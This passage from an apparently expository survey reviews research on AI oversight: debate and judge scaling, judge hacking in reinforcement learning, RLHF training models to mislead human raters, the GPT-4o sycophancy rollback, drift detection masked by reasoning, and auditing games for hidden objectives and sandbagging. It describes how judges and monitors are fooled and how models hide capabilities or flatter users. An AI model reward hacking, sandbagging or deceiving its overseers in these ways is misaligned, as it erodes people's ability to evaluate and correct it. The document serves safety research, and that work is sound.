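In the same data, checking solutions was easier than producing them. Models that solved 60–74% of the problems judged whether solutions were correct with 76–91% accuracy. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of checking, because a judge that accepted every solution would already be right about 60–74% of the time.

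Further argument after the critic's first message made no measurable difference. In the successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals 94–99% of the time. But a weak enough judge may need the rebuttals. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained debaters on a judge's verdicts and found that an extra round helped only after the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning at length.

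### Success as a function of the capability gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how the chance of successful oversight changes as the capability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees widens. They had up to 14 models play four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent. In the debate game, the guard is the judge and the debaters are its opponents. In the other three, the guard looks for a secret killer among the players of Mafia, a hidden fault in a program, or an AI's attempt to escape in a simulated story.

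Each model received two Elo ratings per game, one as guard and one as opponent, on the scale that chess players use. The probability that the guard wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − guard's rating) / 400))

so equal ratings give 50%, and a guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues then related these ratings to each model's general capability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. They expected two plateaus joined by a rising line, because a model below some level of capability cannot play the game at all, and a model above some higher level already plays as well as possible.

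One test used a game in which two programs take turns raising a count by one to four, and the first to reach 21 wins. The programs' ratings roughly followed the expected shape. A program that always stops at 1, 6, 11 and 16 will win, so being more capable doesn't help once a program has found that strategy. If a real oversight task has such a ceiling, a weaker guard that reaches it can do as well as a stronger one.

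The effect of capability on performance differed between the games. In debates about commonly misunderstood facts, more capable models were better judges but no more successful as debaters. In the programming game, greater capability helped the opponent more than the guard. More capable opponents produced more hidden faults that worked, though the faults were no harder to spot.

A trusted model could also oversee one slightly stronger than itself, which would then oversee the next. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each have an 80% chance of success will both succeed only 64% of the time, but several small steps can still be safer than one large one. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for a total gap of 400 points on Chatbot Arena, a gap at which users would prefer the stronger model about ten times out of eleven. With that number of steps, the estimated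 chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for hidden faults and 9.4% for the escape game.

Debate's lead over the other games is misleading, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while a guard who guesses in the other games almost always loses. At this gap, the judge does barely better than guessing.

The estimates are also uncertain. The 14 models covered a range of only 274 points, so estimates for a gap of 400 extend the fitted lines beyond the data. The debates used only 20 questions from each of four datasets. The calculation also assumes that neither side stops improving. If guards stop first, oversight will fail more often than estimated, and if their opponents stop first, it will fail less often.

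## Systems trained to win a judge's approval

Developers use judges to train AI systems as well as to compare them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the judge sometimes accepts wrong answers, the model can raise its score by producing more of them, without getting better at the task. This is called judge hacking, a form of reward hacking. A judge that does well on ordinary answers can therefore fail once a model trains on its verdicts.

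### How training finds a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, which gives a d' of 3.3, and that one wrong answer in a thousand has some feature that makes the judge accept it every time. A test with a thousand wrong answers would include about one of these, so nobody would notice the pattern. But on problems the model can't solve, these answers always earn a reward during training, while other wrong answers earn one only 5% of the time. If training raises their share to 90% of the model's wrong answers, the judge will accept about 90% of wrong answers, and d' will fall to 0.3 even though the judge hasn't changed.

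Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which of a judge's flaws a model would exploit first. A flawed kind of answer can earn rewards only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it, so they multiplied the two rates:

rewarded answers per step = answers per step × share with the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts

With 256 answers per training step, a flaw that appears in 2% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. A flaw that appears in 1% of answers and that the judge accepts 90% of the time is rewarded only about 2.3 times, so the model should learn to exploit the first flaw sooner. The model learned to exploit a flaw in 12 of the 36 main training runs. In all 12, the first flaw it exploited had the highest product of frequency and acceptance rate, but it had the highest acceptance rate in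 only six.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers gave little protection against exploitation. A fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted some flawed answers far more often. Models exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one.

Exploitation occurred only on problems the model rarely solved. The training method compares each answer with other answers to the same problem, and on a hard problem the flawed answer is often the only one that earns a reward. Judge hacking may therefore be most likely on the tasks where developers most need the judge.

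The model produced these flaws too rarely for the experiment, so Lyu and colleagues planted them in its earlier training data. Without planting, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. The study is good evidence about which flaw a model will exploit first, but not about how often judge hacking happens in practice. Accuracy on ordinary answers still has some value. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that more accurate monitors led to less reward hacking, although realistic monitors did worse than idealised ones.

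### Training on human approval

Many developers train language models to give answers that people approve of. Because people rate answers slowly, developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings and score the answers during training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after the model was trained this way.

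In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long story was correct, after reading a model's argument for one of them. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for this task, one based on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. For this task, the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests for each problem, which was similar to how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

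The table shows how often people misjudged answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. The second measure covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | All errors, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, specialised reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
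| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers, although the answers were hardly more often right. With the specialised reward model, people's judgments were less accurate than coin tosses. People spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not trying less hard. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the resulting models misled people far less often.

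The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the judges were experienced readers and programmers, so the time limits probably weakened their judgment more than any capability gap did.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) seriously challenges the study. It examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the stories. The model in training was given only the beginning of each story, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could earn more reward only by making its answers more convincing.

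Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but they used the full stories and a newer language model and made some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy improved little, but the hacking did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the original model did not learn to answer correctly, but it may not be the only reason the model learned to mislead.

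The critics did not repeat the human part of the study or the programming training, in which the code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and say this has happened in released products trained on users' reactions. Wen and colleagues' figures are thus evidence that people can be poor judges of a model that has learned to sound right, but weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such models.

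### The judge's skill or the capability gap

A judge might be easy to hack because it discriminates poorly, or because it is not far enough ahead of the model being trained. Testing one model with several judges can't separate these explanations, because a better judge is also further ahead. Wang (2026, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*) used a crossed design, pairing two models with judges of different sizes so that some pairs had different judges but similar gaps between judge and model.

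The models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, learned to solve school maths problems. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and received each problem and solution, but not the correct answer. Each of the 12 combinations of model and judge had two to four training runs.

In one experiment, the smaller model trained on the verdicts of a judge with 3 billion parameters. On problems not used in training, the judge accepted 91% of the model's answers after training, up from 57%, but 25% were correct, down from 33%. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer after training, it must also have accepted about 88% of the wrong ones.

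The table shows all seven judges of the smaller model, ordered by the area under their ROC curve before training. The next two columns give the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted at the start of training and in steps 101–150. The last column gives the model's accuracy on the other problems after 150 steps, which was 33% at the start.

| Judge | Area under ROC curve | Wrong answers accepted at first | Wrong answers accepted later | Model's final accuracy |
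|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |

The model's average accuracy rose by no more than four percentage points in any of the 12 combinations. To check whether the judges were limiting the gains, Wang also trained both models with the correct answers as the reward. The larger model then gained 5.4 points, but the smaller one made no detectable gain. So the judge did not cause the smaller model's failure to improve in the 57% to 91% case, though the judge did accept far more wrong answers.

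Wang measured the gap as the judge's lead over the model:

lead = log odds(area under the judge's ROC curve) − log odds(model's accuracy)

The lead is 1.7 − (−0.7) = 2.4 for the smaller model and the 3B judge, and 1.9 − 0.4 = 1.5 for the larger model and the 7B judge. If the lead determined how long a judge kept rejecting wrong answers, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7B judge. But its rejection rate for wrong answers halved after about 26 steps, while the 7B judge's took about 90. The 3B judge eventually lost 82% of its initial rejection rate, and the 7B judge 41%. A second comparison, which Wang had also chosen in advance, gave a similar result.

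Across all 12 combinations, judges with a larger area under the ROC curve tended to lose a smaller share of their initial rejection rate by the end (correlation −0.69). The correlation between the share lost and the judge's lead was only −0.30 and could be due to chance. Within each family, the larger judge lost less, but judges of similar size from different families could differ widely. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the Qwen judge lost 37% of its initial rejection rate against the smaller model, the Llama judge 67% and the OLMo judge 85%.

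These results favour the judge's own skill as the explanation, but Wang could not formally separate its effect from that of the gap. The difference between the two correlations has a 95% interval from −0.95 to 0.00. The true uncertainty is greater, because the calculation treats the 12 combinations as independent although they share models and judges. For the speed of hacking, neither correlation was clearly different from zero.

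The study also provides little evidence about judges that are less capable than the model they judge. Only one judge was smaller than its model. It had 0.6 billion parameters and solved almost as many problems as the model did (58.5% against 61%). It lost 98% of its rejection rate, but a 1.5B judge of the same model lost 97%, so a capability gap could hardly have increased the loss. All the models were tiny by current standards, they worked on one kind of problem, and the judges answered yes or no without reasoning first. A large capability gap could still matter, as Engels and colleagues assume in their estimates of oversight.

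Most of the wrong answers that fooled the judges were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In a sample of 220 such answers, 127 set the problem up incorrectly and 54 contained an arithmetic error. The 7B judge accepted one solution that was correct until the last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

### Plausible explanations

Judges can accept more wrong answers even when nobody has trained a system against them. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that can judge answers about images. The judges saw 180 questions about medical images, charts and other pictures, each with a proposed answer; 84 of the answers were right and 96 were wrong. The researchers changed only the explanation that accompanied each answer.

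| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Explanations mainly made judges more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. The average judge's criterion shifted towards acceptance by 0.39 to 0.45 standard deviations, depending on the kind of explanation. Average d' rose by 0.04 to 0.09, which does not clearly show that judges got better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the table's averages, judges without an explanation accepted 77% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones, a d' of about 0.5. With a plain justification, they accepted 87% and 70%, a d' of about 0.6.

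The judges' overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, because accepting more right answers nearly made up for accepting more wrong ones. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would miss this change, but it would still distort a comparison between two systems if only one explained its answers. If both systems were right half the time, these judges would accept about 67% of the answers without explanations and 79% of the answers with explanations.

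Judges became slightly stricter when the explanation was generic text that could accompany any answer, and much stricter when it belonged to another question. Deliberately persuasive explanations worked no better than plain justifications. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not become more lenient with any of the three plausible kinds of explanation.

Knowing the answer only partly protected judges from persuasive arguments. In a separate set of easy questions, the judges could answer 93% correctly on their own, but persuasive arguments still lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

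Telling the judges to be conservative increased their rejection of wrong answers by about a quarter on average, compared with giving them explanations alone. The effect varied by judge, raising one's rejection rate by 23 percentage points and slightly lowering another's. As with the fingerprint novices, a stricter criterion can't make up for a d' of about 0.5.

Cai and colleagues did not train any system on these verdicts. If someone did, the judges would reward an added explanation about as much for a wrong answer as for a right one. The system would probably learn to explain its answers persuasively before it learned to correct them.

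### Training with a critic

Debate may help to prevent judge hacking by giving the judge a reason to doubt a plausible wrong answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tests this with a judge weaker than the model in training. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.)

The model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, learned to solve competition maths problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of them. The model started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and gave eight independent verdicts, and the model's reward was the share that were favourable. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The critic's reward was the share of unfavourable verdicts,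 so it rose whenever the reward for the solution fell.

In ordinary training, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less correlated with the truth. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This would help developers on tasks without known answers, where they can't tell when to stop training.

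Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic (74.7%) than without one (72.6%). Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points lost by relying on the judge, or about 45%.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words. The model then hacked the judge faster. When the model could reply to the critic, its accuracy returned almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. This is some evidence that debate can make up for a weaker judge, though the researchers weakened the judge rather than training a much more capable model.

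The critic can hack the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, its arguments grew longer and it won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, the critic often invented mistakes when it faced the weakened judge, which often accepted them. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters.

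Having the judge compare two solutions instead of giving a verdict on one did not help. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than in ordinary training, because the judge chose partly on things other than correctness. Hamada and colleagues had found that comparisons worked better than ratings, but the models they compared had not been trained on the judge's choices.

A better critic may not be enough either. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with the correct answers, and it learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately. But when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy or too hard to change. All these experiments used maths problems with definite answers. On questions of value or policy, a judge may find it harder to distinguish a sound argument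 from a persuasive one.

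## Detecting a change in a model's dispositions

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. The company's tests had not detected the change, which users noticed within a weekend.

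### What OpenAI knew before the release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version generally did well on offline tests, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of questions, including those that tested behavior. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. But some expert testers who spent time talking to the model worried about its tone and style, and some said it felt slightly off.

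OpenAI overruled the experts because users liked the model, and later called this the wrong decision. None of its release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, so good offline results could not rule it out. The A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A larger A/B test would probably have shown an even clearer preference for the update.

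The update's training had the same weakness as its testing, because both relied partly on user approval. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

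*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to validate users. The team set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. By both accounts, the company gave more weight to the user data than to its testers' doubts.

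OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give expert testing more weight, announce small updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reported sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for its successor, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

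An expert's sense that something is wrong is hard to weigh against such numbers. A company would need to know how often the same experts object to harmless updates (their false-alarm rate) and how large a change its automated tests could miss.

### Two samples of one model

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tries to measure changes in disposition with a stated precision. Kaplan asks two versions of a model the same questions, has an AI judge classify the replies, and defines drift as the difference in how often the two versions give the aligned answer.

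There are three sets of questions. The first has 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would decline access or resources that its task does not require. The second has 30 questions about whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each question in these two sets comes in six paraphrases. The third set has 35 clearly harmful requests that the model should refuse, taken from HarmBench, a standard safety test.

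Every version answers every question twice. Comparing the two sets of answers is a null test because both come from the same model, so the true difference is zero and any measured difference is noise. Wine competitions use repeated samples from one bottle for a similar purpose. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points on self-interest. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance.

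A null test can reveal faults in the procedure, but it cannot show that the judge is accurate. Kaplan (2026), who introduced the method in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, points out that the expected difference is zero for any judge, however biased. A judge that called every reply aligned would pass. An evaluator has to create a real change to show that the method can detect one.

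### Known doses of harmful advice

Kaplan did this by fine-tuning two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions with answers. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a specialised set of examples. Only Qwen3.5-9B can reason at length before answering. Kaplan varied the "dose", the share of questions with subtly harmful answers, from none to all, while keeping the number of questions and the amount of training the same.

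The baseline for drift was a version of each model trained only on correct advice, because fine-tuning can change a model even when the examples are harmless. After this training, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points for Llama and by 31 points for Qwen with its reasoning switched off. Using the original models as the baseline would have wrongly counted these drops as effects of the harmful advice.

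Kaplan defines the smallest detectable drift as the change that a two-sided 5% test would find 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error. On the self-interest questions, this was about 3 percentage points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. The first figure is smaller because Qwen with reasoning on gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, and a rate so close to 100% varies less between samples. On the harmful requests, the smallest detectable drift was 11 to 23 points because there were only 35 requests.

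Detecting smaller drifts takes more questions, and paraphrasing the same questions helps less than adding new ones. Comparing very low rates also takes a lot of data. An evaluator would need about 4,000 independent replies from each version to distinguish a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%.

Most of the noise came from the models' randomness, and the judge contributed only 2–16% of it. Kaplan concludes that more questions would improve precision more than a better judge would. This conclusion applies only to random errors. When the judge classified 600 replies again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. In a separate check of 60 replies, it agreed with the reviewers on 96% of those that took a clear position.

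An overall score can hide a large change in one disposition. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, training on harmful advice lowered the overall aligned rate by only 2.6 points, within the noise, but the self-interest rate fell by about 18 points. Kaplan chose to test self-interest and oversight because of that run, but wrote new questions for the main experiments, so the results do not depend on the questions that happened to show the largest effects.

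### Drift hidden by reasoning

The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often each model gave the aligned answer on self-interest than the same model trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | – |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | – |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
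| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen showed no detectable drift until the harmful share reached 90%. At 75%, the 90% interval for its drift lay within 3 points of zero, so it would have passed a strict equivalence test. With reasoning off, the same model was 30 points less aligned and gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions, compared with 2% with reasoning on.

The judge's mistakes do not seem to explain this. A second AI judge, which graded replies from 1 to 7, also found almost no difference at 75%. Qwen's written reasoning was aligned about as often as its answers, so it does not appear to have been planning misaligned behavior and concealing it. Even a perfect judge would probably have passed the model with reasoning on, because its answers in that setting were nearly unchanged. But operators often shorten reasoning or turn it off to save time and money,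 and the harmful behavior could then appear.

A little reasoning hid most of the drift. At the 75% dose, 256 tokens of reasoning, or roughly 200 words, reduced it from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots or a repeated sentence also seemed to reduce it, from 23 points to about 15, though this result is less certain. Kaplan suggests that the harmful examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how Qwen answers without reasoning first. Reasoning may also restore some of the effect of the model's original safety training.

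Measurements of the models' internal activity did reveal the change. At the 75% dose, a reading associated with power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its value in the fully harmful version. But training on correct advice alone had moved the same reading about twice as far as the harmful advice then moved it. An evaluator can therefore use the reading to detect that a model has changed, but needs a comparison with harmless training to tell whether it has changed for the worse. Outside evaluators usually can't take such readings from commercial models.

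Reasoning may hide slightly less of the drift than the table suggests. When Qwen ran out of tokens before answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again. In an experiment that instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, a drift of about 4 points was detectable at the 75% dose. Most doses had only one training run, and the study covers two small models, so it does not show how much drift reasoning would hide in a larger one.

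### When a judge's errors cancel

Kaplan argues that a judge does not have to be more capable than the model to detect drift. The judge must understand the answers well enough to rate them, but its biases cancel if they are the same for both versions of the model. The experiments did not test this with a weaker judge. They used Llama 3.3 70B, which has about eight times as many parameters as the models it judged.

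The argument can be checked with the relationship behind the earlier correction for a judge's error rates, which Chen and colleagues also use. If a model flatters users in a share p of conversations, a judge with hit rate h and false-alarm rate f measures a rate of

f + (h − f)p

If p changes by an amount D, and h and f stay the same, the measured rate changes by

(h − f)D

The constant f cancels out, so false alarms do not create an apparent change. But the change looks smaller than it is unless the judge is perfect. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

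| Version | True rate of flattery | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2% | 70% | 10% | 11.2% |
| New, with equally obvious flattery | 10% | 70% | 10% | 16.0% |
| New, with subtler flattery | 10% | 20% | 10% | 11.0% |

If the flattery is equally obvious in both versions, the judge measures an increase of 4.8 percentage points instead of 8. This supports Kaplan's argument, because a mediocre judge can still detect the change if it reads enough conversations. By Kaplan's standard of detection, it would need about 800 from each version, compared with about 130 for a perfect judge.

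If the new version's flattery is subtler, the measured increase disappears, even though flattery has become five times as common. If the hit rate is below 22%, the measured rate would fall and the new version would look better than the old one.

The false-alarm rate can change too. Suppose the new version flatters no more often than the old one but has a warmer tone, which raises the judge's false-alarm rate from 10% to 15%. The measured rate then rises from 11.2% to 16.1%, almost the same as if the true rate of flattery had risen to 10%.

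Kaplan says the null test demonstrates the cancellation directly, but a null test compares a model with itself, so the judge's error rates are bound to be the same for both samples. It cannot show whether those rates stay the same when the model changes. The known doses are better evidence because the judge detected the drift they caused, at least with reasoning off, but they cover only changes that resemble the ones Kaplan induced.

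Low and unequal hit rates occur in practice. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that an AI judge monitoring agents that handle transactions recognised only about a fifth of the known error patterns. When the true change between versions is small, even a small difference in hit rate can reverse its apparent direction. In a calculation from Schultzberg's *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a judge with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate recognises 3 percentage points fewer of the good answers from a new version. A real improvement of 2 points then looks like a decline of 0.25 points.

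Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger reversal in real data. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two AI judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points less accurate. The value of h − f was 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's answers, but only 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with the same pair of error rates made the reversal worse. The judges assessed the correctness of two different models' answers, so the errors may be smaller when judges assess the dispositions of two versions of one model. On mathematics questions, where the judges treated the two models more alike, they misjudged the difference by only 4 to 5 points.

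The cancellation is most plausible when an update changes how often a behavior occurs but not how it looks. Training against a judge makes this less likely, because the model can learn the kinds of flattery the judge misses. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If the same grader also produced the published scores, part of the fall from 0.145 to 0.052 could reflect flattery becoming harder to recognise.

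An evaluator can test whether the errors are constant by having experts label conversations from both versions, as Schultzberg recommends. This takes many labels when the behavior is rare. In the illustration, a random sample of 1,000 conversations from the old version would contain only about 20 with flattery, so a measured hit rate of 70% would be uncertain by about 20 points either way. The experts must also be able to recognise the subtler flattery. A weak judge can therefore detect a change but cannot show whether its own errors have changed, and checking that may require the more capable judge that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

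### A stable model may still be unsafe

Finding no change does not show that either version is safe. OpenAI withdrew the April update and restored a version from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the last couple of updates sycophantic. A drift test using the March version as its reference would have passed any new version that flattered users as often and in the same way.

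The measured rate also doesn't show whether a model is safe enough. In the illustration, a measured rate of 11% could mean that the model flatters users in 10% of conversations, if the judge's hit rate is 20%, or in 1.7%, if it is 70%. A developer has to know the judge's error rates and decide what true rate is acceptable. Kaplan's original Qwen model, with reasoning on, complied with 13% of the harmful requests before any fine-tuning, so a later version that did the same would show no drift.

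Small changes can also add up. If every update lowers the aligned rate by one percentage point, a test that reliably detects only changes of 3 points or more will usually miss each one, but after ten updates the rate will be 10 points lower. Developers can guard against this by comparing each version with a fixed early version as well as with its predecessor. All these comparisons assume that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and Kaplan's questions were easy to recognise as a test. Two AI judges gave them an average of 6 out of 7 for how test-like they seemed.

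## Looking for dispositions that a model may hide

Drift tests miss a disposition that a model does not show during testing. Researchers study such cases with auditing games. A red team trains a model to have a disposition that is not obvious from its answers, and a blue team that knows nothing about the training tries to find it. The red team knows which disposition it trained, so researchers can check the blue team's conclusion. Evaluators of ordinary models lack this ground truth.

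In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to give the kinds of answers that it believed reward models score too highly, then asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. All four teams investigated the same altered model, so the experiment did not measure how often they would have wrongly reported a hidden objective in an ordinary model.

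### Two sandbaggers among five models

A model is sandbagging if it hides what it can do, for example by deliberately failing a test of its hacking skills. Its developer might then release it with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could tell sandbagging models from models that were not sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, led the work.

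The red team prepared five models. It trained two of them to do worse on certain tests unless the input contained a password, which let the red team prove that the missing ability was still there. The other three were benign, though two had odd habits such as switching languages mid-reasoning. The blue team had 160 person-hours to question the models, read their answers and examine their internal activity, then another 80 hours when it could also train them. The table shows the probability of sandbagging that the blue team gave each model after each phase.

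| Model | Was it sandbagging? | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team was right only about Oak. It suspected all three benign models and named Cedar, a sandbagger, as the only one fit to deploy. Even the verdict on Oak was partly luck, because the team gave a 75% chance that Oak was sandbagging on hacking exercises, which was true, but a 92% chance that it was sandbagging on a reasoning test, which was false. With training, the team was right about two models out of five.

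There are six ways to pair a sandbagger with a benign model. The blue team at first gave the sandbagger the higher probability of sandbagging in two of these pairs, and later in three and a half, counting a tie as half. The areas under the ROC curve are therefore 0.33 and 0.58. With so few models, neither differs reliably from the 0.5 expected from guessing.

A capability gap does not explain the failure. Both sandbaggers were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, and the auditors were specialists with modern tools. The task was harder than a developer's in one respect, because the rules did not let the blue team compare a model with its original. A developer checking an update normally has the earlier version.

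### Which evidence helped

Reading the answers was the least useful approach. Cedar's mistakes resembled those of a weaker model. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones, it counted the trombones once and answered 8 instead of 11. Such an answer doesn't show that the model could have answered correctly. The benign models also had odd habits that made them look suspicious.

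The blue team also used probes, which are simple classifiers that detect patterns in a model's internal activity, to look for signs of deception. The probes correctly signalled deception in one sandbagger on many tests. But they also responded to harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them. Taylor and colleagues think the team would have done somewhat better if it had.

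Training was the most informative method. Training a sandbagger on a single correct worked example from a test restored its full performance on that test, which is how the team caught Cedar. However, benign models sometimes improved too, so a jump in performance did not prove sandbagging. The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on the hacking exercises or train Yew at all. Taylor and colleagues later found that this training would probably have exposed Oak and cleared Yew, although Baobab would still have looked suspicious on some tests. They already knew which models were sandbagging by then, so this is weaker evidence than the results of the game.

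A developer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to decide whether it is sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend training the model on a few correct examples and then measuring its performance. But in the game, those examples came from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. For the most capable models, there may be no stronger model, and human experts would have to solve the tasks. Restoring a model's performance also doesn't show why it had underperformed, so its disposition remains unknown.

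### Planted and natural dispositions

A planted disposition may be harder to find than one that arises by accident. The red team directly trained its models to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about when to do it. A model that developed sandbagging on its own might have to plan it in writing, which an auditor could read. Taylor and colleagues reply that their game represents a developer who sets out to fool evaluators, and future models that may not need written reasoning. They concede that the game is probably too pessimistic about current models.

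Planted sandbagging may also be easier to find than sandbagging that arises naturally. Training quickly undid the password-based sandbagging, but a model that underperformed in pursuit of some goal might resist the training. Taylor and colleagues also acknowledge this and advise caution about their most encouraging result. The game is therefore useful for learning how a detection method can fail, but its hit rate and false-alarm rate do not carry over to natural cases.

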